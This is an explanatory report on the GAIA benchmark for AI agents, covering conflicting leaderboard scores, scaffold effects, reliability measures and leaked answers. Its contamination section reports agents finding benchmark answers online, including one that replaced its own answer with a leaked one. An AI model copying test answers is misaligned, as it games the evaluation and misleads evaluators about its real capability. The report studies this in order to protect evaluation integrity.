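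The leaderboard entry shows a Level 3 score of 87.76% (43 of 49 questions), while the company reports 89.80% (44 of 49). Both give 91 of 93 at Level 1 and 146 of 159 at Level 2. Only the company's Level 3 figure brings the total to 281, so it is almost certainly correct. The leaderboard entry also lists an NVIDIA orchestrator model that the company doesn't mention, which suggests that details of two entries were mixed up.

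The leading system scored 93.36%, which is 281 of the 301 test questions. At the human rates for each level, an annotator would answer about 276 correctly. The gap of about five questions is too small to show that the system is more accurate, because its score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 96%. At Level 2, the system and the annotators both scored 91.8%.

A score this high is a little puzzling because the developer anivenu's audit judged 27 of the 165 validation questions defective. At the same rate, the test set would have about 49 defective questions, yet the leading system missed only 20. Either fewer of the test questions are defective, or the system gave the stored answer to many questions that the audit would reject. It could have done so without cheating, by reading a badly worded question the way the annotators did.

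### Why two GAIA scores are often not comparable

Sources report three different GAIA scores for Manus. Steel.dev lists 86.5%, Dastidar gives about 73.4%, and Dupple's marketing post *How Leni beat Genspark and Manus on the GAIA benchmark in 2026* (2026) gives 57.7%. These scores are consistent if 86.5% is the Level 1 score, 57.7% is the Level 3 score and 73.4% is the average over the validation set. The Level 2 score would then be about 70%, and treating Steel.dev's figure as an overall score would overestimate Manus by 13 points.

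A more basic problem is that "GAIA" can refer to several sets of questions, including the validation and test sets. Hugging Face has closed the validation leaderboard because it was "no longer informative", but many papers still use the validation set.

Others use only the 103 text-only validation questions, which excludes errors in handling images, recordings and spreadsheets. Lacking an image tool doesn't lower a system's score on this subset but might lower it a lot on the full set. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) marks which published scores come from the subset. The paper's own web-search system scores between 61.8% and 81.2% depending on the model it uses, so identifying a score also requires naming the model.

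*Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) introduces an "augmented GAIA" of 378 tasks. One agent scored 76.4% on the ordinary validation set and 59.5% on the augmented one. Its score fell from 86.8% to 62.0% at Level 1 but barely changed at Level 3.

In the same paper, two agents scored 57.7% and 46.2% on the 26 Level 3 questions. The difference is only three correct answers, 15 against 12, and the paper's statistical test finds that it is not significant.

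The number of attempts can also affect a score. Mialon and colleagues averaged three runs where they could, but Hugging Face states that the leaderboard shows only the best run. A developer who submits many versions and sees each score can keep the changes that happen to suit the test questions, without seeing any answers. CustomGPT.ai's entry has the version number 22. Trase improved its test score partly by looking for questions it might have missed because of network errors.

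Results on Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) are more uniform, because one team reproduces all the runs. In its *GAIA Benchmark* table, the best of 23 entries, a single run with Claude Opus 4, scores 64.85% on the validation set. HAL's *Benchmark* page for GAIA covers repeated runs and rates how consistent their outcomes are. The most accurate agent there scores 79.2%, with an outcome consistency of 0.84 out of 1. An agent that scores 12.9% has the same consistency, because repeatedly failing the same questions also counts as consistent.

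Most of the leading entries combine several models. OPS-Agentic-Search uses six model families, including Qwen, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) describes a system that combines ReAct agents with agents that plan first and then execute, and a critic model coordinates them by voting. Steel.dev warns that these systems' scores usually can't be credited to any one model. The scores show what a team can achieve with every available model and a generous budget, but they don't help someone decide which model to buy.

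A Hugging Face page for Agents-A1, an open model, lists a score of 96.04% on GAIA, higher than any on the official leaderboard. The page doesn't name the question set, and the percentage doesn't match a whole number of right answers out of 103, 165 or 301 questions. The score could be an average of several runs. It shouldn't count as a record until someone can establish what it measures.

### One agent, three scores

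Leni's makers had to correct their own result, which is the clearest example of how selection changes a score. The company first reported 77.6% on the validation set, or 128 of 165. Dastidar re-graded the stored runs and found that this figure mixed different rules. The Level 2 score, 65 of 86, came from a single attempt. At Level 1, a question counted as solved if any of three runs solved it, which gave 47 of 53. The Level 3 score drew on more than one series of runs.

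Dastidar replaced this with two figures. Leni scores 75.2% (124 of 165) when one attempt per question is counted, and 83.0% (137 of 165) when a question counts as solved if any run ever solved it. The agent is the same in both cases, so the scoring rule alone accounts for the difference of almost eight points, which is more than Deep Research gained from sampling 64 answers.

A user couldn't get the 83.0% result in practice, because they would have to already know which of the agent's several answers to each question was right. It also differs from the best run on the leaderboard, where every answer must come from the same submission. Leni's four complete runs of Level 1 solved 44, 43, 43 and 43 of the 53 questions. Picking the best run adds one question to the usual result, while counting a question as solved if any of three runs solved it adds three or four.

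The 75.2% score uses the last completed attempt at each question, so it can exclude a run that broke off for technical reasons. The 95% confidence interval runs from 68.0% to 81.1%, and correcting for possible leaks of the public answers could lower the score further.

Dupple's claim that Leni "beat" Genspark and Manus does not hold after the correction. Dupple gives Level 3 scores of 58.8% for Genspark and 57.7% for Manus. The withdrawn total implies that Leni answered 16 of 26 questions correctly, or 61.5%, which is ahead of both. The corrected count is 15 of 26, or 57.7%, which is below Genspark and tied with Manus. Dastidar calls the three systems statistically indistinguishable and describes the study as a vendor's evaluation of its own product. The company had not yet submitted Leni to the test set.

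### Was solving GAIA a milestone?

Mialon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that solving GAIA would be a milestone in AI research. They argued that a system that solved it could be judged against the standard of a *t-AGI*, a system that outperforms most human experts on most tasks when the experts have a fixed time *t* for each. The annotators' answering times would serve as *t*. They also thought the system would arguably count as a "competent" general AI, one level above ChatGPT on a scale that other researchers had proposed.

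The GAIA paper sets no threshold for "solved", but the human score is the natural one, and several systems have now passed it. In 2023 no system tested in the paper answered any Level 3 question correctly, while the leading system of 2026 answers about nine in ten. Systems can now find facts in several sources, combine them and give a precise answer about as reliably as the human annotators did.

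The inference from there to general AI is weaker. The definition of t-AGI covers most tasks and compares systems with experts, whereas GAIA covers one broad kind of task and compares them with non-specialists. Even if general AI depends on matching the average person's robustness, as Mialon and colleagues argued, a system could be that robust on research questions but not elsewhere.

There is some evidence of this. GPT-5, a component of several leading GAIA systems, scores 42.1% overall on Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* but 79.6% in its search category, the part closest to GAIA. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so these scores are better evidence of what strong GAIA components lacked than of how the best models of late 2026 perform.

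Newer models can handle tasks that take much longer than a quarter of an hour. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page includes a test of tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take several hours, on which the best model, Sonnet 5.5, scores 75.5%. But *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12% on its new benchmark. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. The low score shows that much difficult work lies beyond anything in GAIA, though it doesn't put models below the average person, who would struggle with most of those fields.

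None of these tests used the systems that lead GAIA, so nobody knows how those systems would do. Developers built them to find short, checkable answers, and the same scaffolds might not help with a legal brief or a chip layout. CustomGPT.ai itself says its score does not mean general AI.

Evaluators have largely stopped using GAIA. Artificial Analysis, an independent company, does not list it among the current or retired evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the guide to its tests.

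GAIA remains unsolved under Mialon and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires a system to be able to work unsupervised. The best system gets one question in fifteen wrong. Some of those errors may be due to mistakes in the benchmark, but a user would still have to check the system's answers.

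## How much of a GAIA score comes from the software around the model

The systems at the top of GAIA's leaderboard differ in their models and tools as well as their scaffolds, so comparing their scores can't isolate how much the scaffold contributes. In a controlled experiment reported in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five recent models the same questions, changing only the scaffold, and found that one model's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points. About half of that figure depends on how to count runs that a software fault cut short, and a difference in browsing tools may explain much of it.

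### Three scaffolds, five models and 139 questions

Starace, an independent researcher, pre-registered the experiment in May 2026, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data, and released the results in June. The five models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (from most to least capable), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each model attempted all 53 Level 1 and 86 Level 2 questions in the validation set three times with each of the three scaffolds. Of the 6,255 runs, 5,907 finished without a technical error. Starace ran them in Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute, and used GAIA's official scoring function.

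The baseline scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, the default in Inspect's version of GAIA. The model could use a command line, Python and a web browser.

In the second scaffold, which Starace calls Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plays three roles. As planner, it writes a short list of next steps, but may not use tools or answer the question. As actor, it carries out the steps and submits an answer. As rater, it decides whether the answer is right and in the correct format, without access to the stored answer. If it rejects the answer, it gives a reason and the planner revises the plan. On the clinical trial question, for example, the actor might return the planned enrolment instead of the actual one, and a good rater would notice and send the answer back.

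The third scaffold, planner-then-executor, has only two phases. The model writes a detailed plan without using any tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. It never revises the plan, and no rater checks the answer.

Most of the unfinished runs ended because Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's own software library couldn't read. Starace patched the library partway through, but the error still ended some runs. In total it ended 314 runs, all with Claude models and none with the ReAct loop, which fetched web pages differently.

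Starace therefore reports the results in several ways. The "primary slice" includes every run and counts the broken ones as wrong. The "robust slice" leaves out the 314 runs with this fault. The table gives Level 2 accuracy in the primary slice, with the robust figure in brackets where it differs.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap between best and worst, in points |
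|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% (50.7%) | 22.5% (24.5%) | 20.2 (26.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% (74.4%) | 59.7% (71.0%) | 9.7 (22.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% (83.7%) | 65.5% (82.4%) | 14.0 (27.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 |

### Four predictions

Starace predicted that at least one model's Level 1 scores would differ by at least 10 points depending on the software around it. Haiku scored 45.9% with both the ReAct loop and Planner-Actor-Rater, but 22.6% with planner-then-executor, a gap of 23 points.

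The smallest gaps may be due to chance. The gap between the best and worst of three scores can't be negative, so random variation alone will produce one. For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the best and worst scaffolds is −1.6 to 13.2 points, which includes zero.

The second prediction was that the scaffold would matter less for the three flagship models (Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5) than for Sonnet and Haiku, because a more capable model should need less help. A statistical test confirmed that the scaffold's effect differs between models, but the differences don't follow capability. In the robust slice, Opus has the largest gap at Level 2, and Starace rejects the prediction. At Level 1, however, the gaps in the same slice are in the predicted order, with 25.0 points for Haiku, 13.4 for Sonnet and 2.9 for Opus.

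Starace offers two explanations and accepts that the data aren't enough to tell which is right. On harder questions, a capable model may have more ability for a poor scaffold to waste. Or Level 1 may be so easy for Opus that it scores close to its maximum with any scaffold, and differences appear only on harder questions.

However, the rejection depends heavily on Opus. GPT-5.5 is the most accurate model with the ReAct loop and has the smallest gap. In the robust slice, the average gap at Level 2 is 16.8 points for the three flagship models and 24.2 for Sonnet and Haiku. Stronger models may still tend to depend less on their scaffolds, but five models are too few to establish that, and Opus would be a large exception.

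The third prediction was that Planner-Actor-Rater would beat the ReAct loop at Level 2 but not at Level 1. It beat ReAct at Level 2 for the Claude models, by 28 points for Opus, 22 for Sonnet and 19 for Haiku in the robust slice. Gemini gained 6 points and GPT-5.5 gained 2, but both gains could be due to chance. Starace concludes that the advantage depends on a model's family, not its capability, because Opus and Haiku both benefited despite being at opposite ends of Anthropic's range.

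Gemini, however, scored almost 17 points higher with the planner-then-executor scaffold than with the ReAct loop, even though planner-then-executor gave Haiku its worst results. Haiku may need a rater to reject its weak answers, while Gemini may do well enough with a good plan, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. A developer who finds the best scaffold for one company's model can't assume that it will suit another's.

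The last prediction, that planning first would help most on questions with attached documents, failed. Only 16 questions came with a document, ten of them at Level 2. Gemini and GPT-5.5 both answered all ten correctly with the ReAct loop, so planning first couldn't raise their scores on those questions.

### Tool calls, recovery and cost

Averaged over the five models, a Level 2 attempt took 22.0 tool calls with the ReAct loop, 8.8 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6.4 with planner-then-executor. The ReAct loop also took the longest, at 151 seconds per completed attempt, compared with 115 and 93 for the other two. Part of the difference in tool calls may come from the browser, which needs a separate call for each click.

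Starace also measured how often an agent still got the right answer after a tool call had failed. At Level 2, the average was 38% for the ReAct loop, 57% for Planner-Actor-Rater and 51% for planner-then-executor. The 57% is unreliable because the average gives every model equal weight, and Haiku's 100% comes from a single attempt. GPT-5.5 and Opus each recovered about as often with the ReAct loop as with Planner-Actor-Rater. The evidence for planner-then-executor is somewhat better, since Opus recovered in 10 of 17 attempts with a failed tool call, compared with 6 of 21 with the ReAct loop.

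Gemini with planner-then-executor was both the most accurate combination at Level 2 and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. The most expensive was Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater, at $1.20, or $0.97 without the faulty runs. Starace calculated these costs from token counts and list prices, so they may not match the actual bills.

### Is the largest gap 14 points or 28?

With Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus got 180 of 258 attempts at Level 2 questions right. The fault ended 43 of the other attempts. Opus scored 69.8% (180/258) in the primary slice, which counts those 43 as wrong, and 83.7% (180/215) in the robust slice, which leaves them out. With the ReAct loop, which the fault never affected, Opus scored 55.8% (144/258). Planner-Actor-Rater therefore scored 14 points higher than ReAct in the primary slice and 28 points higher in the robust slice.

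Starace prefers the robust slice because a fault in Anthropic's software has nothing to do with the quality of a scaffold. But leaving out the 43 attempts assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest, and they would probably have succeeded less often. Starace traces the fault to runs in which Inspect had removed earlier web addresses from the model's input to save space. This happens in long runs, which agents tend to need for hard questions. If half of the 43 attempts had succeeded, Opus would have scored 78% and the gap would have been 22 points.

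A third slice keeps only the 80 Level 2 questions that every combination of model and scaffold completed at least once, and it gives a gap of 13.7 points. It still counts broken runs on those questions as wrong, so it has the same bias as the primary slice and is not independent evidence for the lower figure. Opus's first attempts would make a fairer comparison, because the fault affected only its second and third.

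### Other weaknesses of the experiment

A more serious problem is that the scaffolds had different tools. The pre-registered plan was to give all three the same tools, but in the runs the ReAct loop kept Inspect's default browser, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. Where possible, the search tool used the search service of the model's own provider. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with the ReAct loop therefore reflect differences in both the scaffolds and their tools.

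Only Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor can be compared fairly, because they had identical tools. In the robust slice at Level 2, Haiku scored 26 points higher with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. For the other three models, the difference was less than 5 points (1.3 for Opus) and could be chance.

So the way a scaffold divides up the work clearly matters for two of the five models. The 28-point difference in Opus's scores is almost entirely between the scaffold with the browser and the two with web search. Tools are part of a scaffold, so this is still an effect of the software around the model. But it is weak evidence that a planner or a rater helped Opus, because a better search tool could have had the same effect. The same doubt applies to the split between model families.

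Starace also ran every model without its reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it replies. Starace had intended to switch it on, but the cost was unpredictable in pilot runs. The comparison between scaffolds is still fair because the mode was off for all of them. Leaving it off may exaggerate the benefit of planning, though, because a model in reasoning mode can plan without a separate planner.

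Level 3 was left out to limit the size of the experiment. Its questions are long and give an agent the most chances to go wrong, so the results may not apply to them. A model that has memorized some of the validation set's public answers may also depend little on its scaffold.

Some runs failed for reasons unrelated to the model's ability or the scaffold. One question asks for the last word before the second chorus of a Michael Jackson single. Anthropic's content filter repeatedly blocked the Claude models' replies to it, possibly because the replies quoted lyrics. Starace also ran out of Anthropic credits twice, which led to 1,446 rejected requests and a second round of runs.

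### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Older models show gaps of a similar size. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes a common harness for agent tests and reports the results of 21,730 runs with it. The runs cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks, including tests of web browsing, programming, scientific research and customer service.

A developer uses the harness by wrapping an agent in one Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. The harness runs each task in a separate environment and tracks the cost of every model call. It can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. Because the agent and the benchmark are separate, the team can change the scaffold or the model without rewriting the test.

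On GAIA, the team used two scaffolds. Hugging Face's Open Deep Research is built for web research, while Princeton's own HAL Generalist Agent uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on several benchmarks. These are the models that ran with both, and "high" and "low" refer to the amount of reasoning:

| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2% | 35.8% |
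| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.4% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.3% | 57.6% |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 30.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.7% | 19.4% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning scored 28 points higher with the generalist scaffold than with Open Deep Research, while Claude Opus 4 scored 27 points lower. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% with both. It beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning by 14.5 points with Open Deep Research and trailed it by 14.5 with the generalist scaffold, so results from one scaffold alone don't show which model is better at GAIA in general.

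Each figure comes from a single run on 165 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Differences of 27 or 28 points are too large to be chance, but they could come from faults rather than the scaffold's design. With Open Deep Research, for example, the newer Claude Opus 4.1 scored 28.5%, half of Claude Opus 4's score. A model is unlikely to get that much worse from one version to the next, so something in the scaffold or its connection to the model may have failed.

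Kapoor and colleagues report that an agent that reaches a provider's request limit may stop without reporting an error, and the harness then marks the answer as wrong. They also report that Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model without changing the name. They searched the records of runs on three other benchmarks and found that roughly 40% of failed tasks involved at least one obstacle in the scaffold or environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Using the same kind of search, they also found agents looking up benchmark answers online.

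Starace left out Level 3, where the gap may be different. In the *GAIA Benchmark* table, the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high reasoning grows from 23 points at Level 1 to 35 at Level 3, but the gap for Claude Opus 4 shrinks from 32 to 12. Level 3 has only 26 questions, so these two cases don't establish a trend.

The scaffold also affects the cost. Claude Opus 4 with Open Deep Research scored 57.6% and cost $1,686 for one pass through the validation set, while o4-mini, with low reasoning and the generalist scaffold, scored 58.2% for $73. Between them, the combinations of model and scaffold solved 159 of the 165 questions, but no single combination solved more than 107.

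Results on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark for using websites, also support the idea that different companies' models suit different scaffolds. Claude models did better with a scaffold called Browser-Use, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. This agrees with Starace's finding about model families and doesn't depend on Inspect's browser.

### More reasoning did not reliably help

The HAL paper reports in its summary that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but its detailed results are a little weaker. More reasoning gave *equal or lower* accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, each with the same model, scaffold and benchmark. A fair coin tossed 36 times has about a one in five chance of landing heads at least 21 times, so this is poor evidence that reasoning does harm, though it better supports the claim that extra reasoning brought no dependable gain.

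GAIA's results are also mixed. With Open Deep Research, higher reasoning effort lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by about one point and Claude Opus 4.1's by three, but raised o4-mini's by eight. With the generalist scaffold, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by eight points and lowered o4-mini's by four. Whether more reasoning helps may depend on the scaffold too, though most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

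"High" reasoning for the Claude models also meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so the results are weak evidence about current models with much larger budgets.

### Does a more accurate agent also behave more reliably?

Another Princeton study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models the same ReAct-style scaffold and ran each model five times on every validation question. The study first appeared in February 2026, but the figures below come from HAL's later *Benchmark* page for GAIA.

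The researchers measure *outcome consistency* by taking the share *p* of an agent's runs that answered a question correctly, calculating (2*p* − 1)², and averaging the results over all the questions. The result for a question is 1 if all five runs were right or all five were wrong, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The four most accurate agents score 0.83 or 0.84. An agent would score 0.84 if its runs split four to one on a quarter of the questions and agreed on the rest.

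This variation remained even though the researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever they could. They attribute it to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. Agents chose fairly similar actions from run to run, but the order varied more.

*Calibration* measures how closely an agent's confidence matches its accuracy. The agent rates its confidence after each task, and about 80% of the answers it rates at 80% should be correct. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Scores on GAIA range from 0.38 for the least accurate agent to 0.97 for one that answers 68.5% of the questions correctly.

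An agent can be well calibrated overall and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in finding the mistakes. The researchers also calculate how often a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The most accurate agent, which answers 79.2% of questions correctly, scores 0.57, the lowest of all 15, so a user could learn little from its confidence ratings about which answers to check.

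*Robustness to rewording* is an agent's accuracy on reworded questions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. GPT-4o reworded each question in five ways meant to keep its meaning. The most accurate agent scores 0.88, so its accuracy falls from 79% to about 70%. Another agent scores 0.96, and its accuracy falls from 73% to about 70%, so the ranking of these two agents depends partly on GAIA's exact wording.

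Some of this loss may come from errors in GPT-4o's rewrites. A rewrite can easily drop a date or make a phrase ambiguous, so an agent may give a different answer without misunderstanding anything.

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, confidence and robustness into one reliability score. They find that this score barely improved on GAIA over 24 months of new models, despite large gains in accuracy. Among the 15 agents on the *Benchmark* page, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable (the correlation is about 0.76), but ten extra points of accuracy go with only about 0.02 more reliability.

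That doesn't necessarily mean progress was slow, because the two scales aren't comparable. The overall score includes tests with simulated tool failures and changed data formats, on which most agents already score close to 1, so it has less room to rise. An agent can also score well by failing consistently. One agent with an accuracy of 25.7% has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as another with 76.2%. The separate measures are more useful. They show that the best agents now give fairly consistent results but still can't identify their own mistakes.

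Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold for each benchmark and warn that others could give different results. A scaffold with a rater that sends weak answers back to the agent, for instance, might make the agent more consistent or just give it another chance to change its answer.

### One fixed scaffold, or the best one for each model?

If scaffolds matter this much, evaluators could require every model to use the same one to make scores comparable. When one team tests its model with a scaffold it has refined for months and another uses a default, the difference in their scores may have nothing to do with the models. Kapoor and colleagues found this problem was common. Of the nine benchmarks they chose, only two had earlier results for four or more of their models with the same scaffold. A fixed scaffold is also cheaper and easier for others to reproduce.

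But the same scaffold isn't equally good for every model. In Starace's robust slice at Level 2, GPT-5.5 ranks first among the models with the ReAct loop, Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater, and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Some of the margins are small, but the choice among these scaffolds largely determines which model ranks first.

Rankings may be more stable across a wider range of scaffolds. Starace cites a 2026 study by Franck Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which scores shifted with the scaffold but the order of the agents stayed much the same. This is compatible with the HAL results if most models' scores are far enough apart that changing the scaffold does not reorder them. The leading models usually have similar scores, so a change of scaffold could still affect their order.

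The alternative is to let each developer use its best scaffold. This suits anyone who wants to know the most a model can do, including evaluators checking whether it could do something dangerous. A weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless. Starace cites an earlier study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little effort on the scaffold and 62% with more. The evaluation group METR treats its results as lower bounds for this reason. It spent two to three weeks of engineering time on the scaffolds for two of the models it tested, and less on the others.

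The main weakness of this approach is that developers put unequal effort into their scaffolds. A developer with more time and money will find a better scaffold, and nobody can tell whether the best one so far is close to the best possible. Repeated tuning can also overfit a scaffold to the public questions.

The better choice depends on what the score is for. A company that has already built a product should test new models in its own scaffold, because that is where they will run. A safety evaluator should use the strongest scaffold it can find. Neither method is enough for a general comparison of models. In that case, it makes more sense to test each model with several scaffolds and report the range of scores along with the costs.

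Starace recommends testing with at least one other scaffold to see whether a result depends on the scaffold. This can be inexpensive. Starace estimates that testing one model with one scaffold, making three attempts at each of the 139 questions, cost between $41 and $272.

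## Leaked answers and changing web pages

Agents taking the GAIA test use the open web, where they may find the answers and score points without doing the research. Researchers call an agent's access to test answers *contamination*, whether it comes through training data or during the test itself. A page the agent needs may also have changed or disappeared since the annotators used it, so even a careful search can end in a wrong answer. Leaked answers raise scores and changed or missing pages lower them, so one GAIA score can contain both errors.

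### What Mialon and colleagues expected

Mialon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that GAIA was likely to decay, either because models would train on the answers or because information would vanish from the web. They were confident that their precautions would keep it relevant until a system solved it. They chose answers that did not appear online in plain text, used exact grading so that a vague memory of an answer would not be enough, and relied on records of agents' steps that anyone could check. If these precautions failed, they could add new questions.

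The GAIA team thought some web sources were likely to last, such as Wikipedia, the preprint site arXiv, and Papers With Code, which linked research papers to their software. Papers With Code closed in July 2025.

The GAIA paper lists ways the benchmark might decay, but does not include an agent looking up the answer during the test. In 2023 there was little for an agent to find, but the release of the validation set then put each question, its answer and the annotator's steps in one file.

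### How the validation answers spread

At first, anyone could open the dataset's page on Hugging Face without logging in. Bing indexed the page, and its search results then showed some validation questions with their answers, so an agent could read an answer without opening the page. Hugging Face responded by requiring users to log in and accept conditions before downloading the dataset. It says this is meant to stop bots from copying the data, and it asks users not to repost the validation or test set where web crawlers can reach it.

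Gating the dataset can't prevent copies from spreading, because anyone who gets access can upload the data elsewhere. By 2026, the known public sources of GAIA material included a file from another web-agent project and one from a course on building agents.

The leaderboard originally accepted results for both the validation and test questions, according to Hugging Face's earlier instructions to developers. It now accepts only test results. Hugging Face says the validation ranking had become uninformative, but gives no other reason and no date for the change. The validation leaderboard was still ranking systems in October 2024 and had closed by the time the page listed the leading test entry of June 2026.

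That explanation doesn't mention leaks, although public answers are the obvious reason to distrust a validation ranking. Developers had also been adjusting their scaffolds to the same 165 questions for a long time, which could have made the ranking uninformative even if no agent had seen the answers.

### Agents that found the answers

The best-known evidence that agents look up answers comes from Kapoor and colleagues, though it concerns AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web tasks, and not GAIA. They had a language model search the records of AssistantBench runs for signs of cheating and other problems. In eight cases an agent had found the correct answer in a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper on arXiv.

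Kapoor and colleagues summarise this as agents searching for the benchmark instead of solving the task, but the three examples they publish are milder. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset and kept working without using it. In another, the same model noted that the dataset was meant for benchmarking AI agents. In the third, GPT-4.1 came across the answer in a summary of a paper and decided to solve the task itself.

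However, eight may be an undercount. The team checked samples of flagged runs for false alarms, but did not measure how many cases the search missed, because the records are long and complicated. They also didn't search their GAIA records this way. Those runs used the public validation questions, so the agents had a similar opportunity to find answers online, but the study can't show how often they did.

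The same method uncovered a leak in the official software for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The software included a scaffold with worked examples for the model to imitate, and some of those examples came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discarded the results of their runs with this scaffold, which had cost about $1,000.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured how much leaked answers help search agents. They tested three agents from the company Perplexity on three benchmarks, which again did not include GAIA. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, each agent retrieved a Hugging Face copy of the question and its answer about 3.4% of the time. One agent worked out its own answer, saw a different one in the leaked dataset and submitted that instead.

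These questions might have been easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, that lowers the score on the whole exam by half a point at most. On GAIA's validation set, half a point would be less than one question. But this figure covers only one website, and a benchmark with more copies online could leak more answers.

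Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues suspect that several of the search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. If so, contamination during a test depends partly on the scaffold, and two agents with the same model could find different numbers of leaked answers.

### Seven suspicious answers

The most detailed figures for GAIA itself come from the makers of Leni, the business agent that scored 75.2% on the validation set. Dastidar searched the records of all 803 stored runs for the addresses of pages known to contain GAIA material, such as the dataset's page and the GAIA paper. Records of 25 runs, covering 12 questions, contained such an address.

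Seven of the 25 were among the 165 runs that make up the 75.2% score, and all seven had the right answer. If they count as failures, the number of correct answers falls from 124 to 117, and the score to 70.9%.

Leni's score without contamination could be below 70.9%, the figure Dastidar calls a conservative lower bound, because the scan may have missed some leaks. It could only find addresses that were already on its list, so it would miss a copy on an unknown blog. It would also miss an answer that the model had memorised in training, because the agent would not need to visit any page.

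It could also be well above that. In nearly all the flagged runs, the address appeared only in a list of search results, and the agent did not open the page. The agent may still have seen the answer, since Bing had once shown answers in the results themselves. But it may also have ignored the listing and done the research, or seen an entry that didn't reveal the answer.

Leaving out the seven flagged questions gives a middle estimate of 117 out of 158, or 74.1%. An agent with that success rate would answer seven out of seven typical questions correctly about 12% of the time, so getting all seven flagged questions right is only weak evidence that leaks helped.

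The number of copied answers could therefore be higher or lower than the number of flagged runs, because the scan flags some runs in which the agent copied nothing and misses any copying from unlisted sources. The original 75.2% is more reliable as an upper limit than 70.9% is as a lower limit, because finding the right answer will rarely make an agent do worse.

Dastidar also looked for test questions in 30,104 messages from users of Leni's product, because the company trains its smaller models partly on users' reactions. Four messages contained benchmark questions almost word for word, including two from GAIA's validation set. All four came from internal testing in March 2026. The company says it excludes its test accounts from training, but outsiders can't verify this. A developer could accidentally contaminate its own training data by trying out its product on benchmark questions.

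### Pages that changed

Mialon and colleagues reported in 2023 that GAIA was robust to changes on the web. Less than three years later, anivenu identified 27 defective validation questions, and changed or missing sources were one of the two main causes. Some databases had recalculated figures or filled in missing records, some pages had disappeared, and some websites had removed a feature that a question relied on.

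A changed page can be a bigger problem than a missing one. If a page is missing, the agent gets an error and can look for an archived copy. But if a database has recalculated a figure since the annotator saw it, the agent finds a clear answer on the right page, with no sign that the figure has changed. The grader then marks the answer wrong even though the agent made no mistake.

A date in the question helps only if the information for that date is still available. The astronaut question is about time in space "as of August 2023", which an agent can work out from later records because the flights ended long ago. A date is less likely to help with a question about a figure in a live database, since the database may keep only the latest value.

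By the summer of 2025, users had opened at least five discussions on the dataset's page about answers they thought were wrong. Hugging Face updated the dataset in October 2025 but described only a change of file format. The July 2026 audit started from that updated version, so the 27 defects remained after the update.

If the audit is right, an agent that answered every sound question correctly and missed all the defective ones would score 138 out of 165, or 83.6%. A validation score far above that would suggest the agent had found archived pages, interpreted badly worded questions the way the annotators did, or seen the stored answers.

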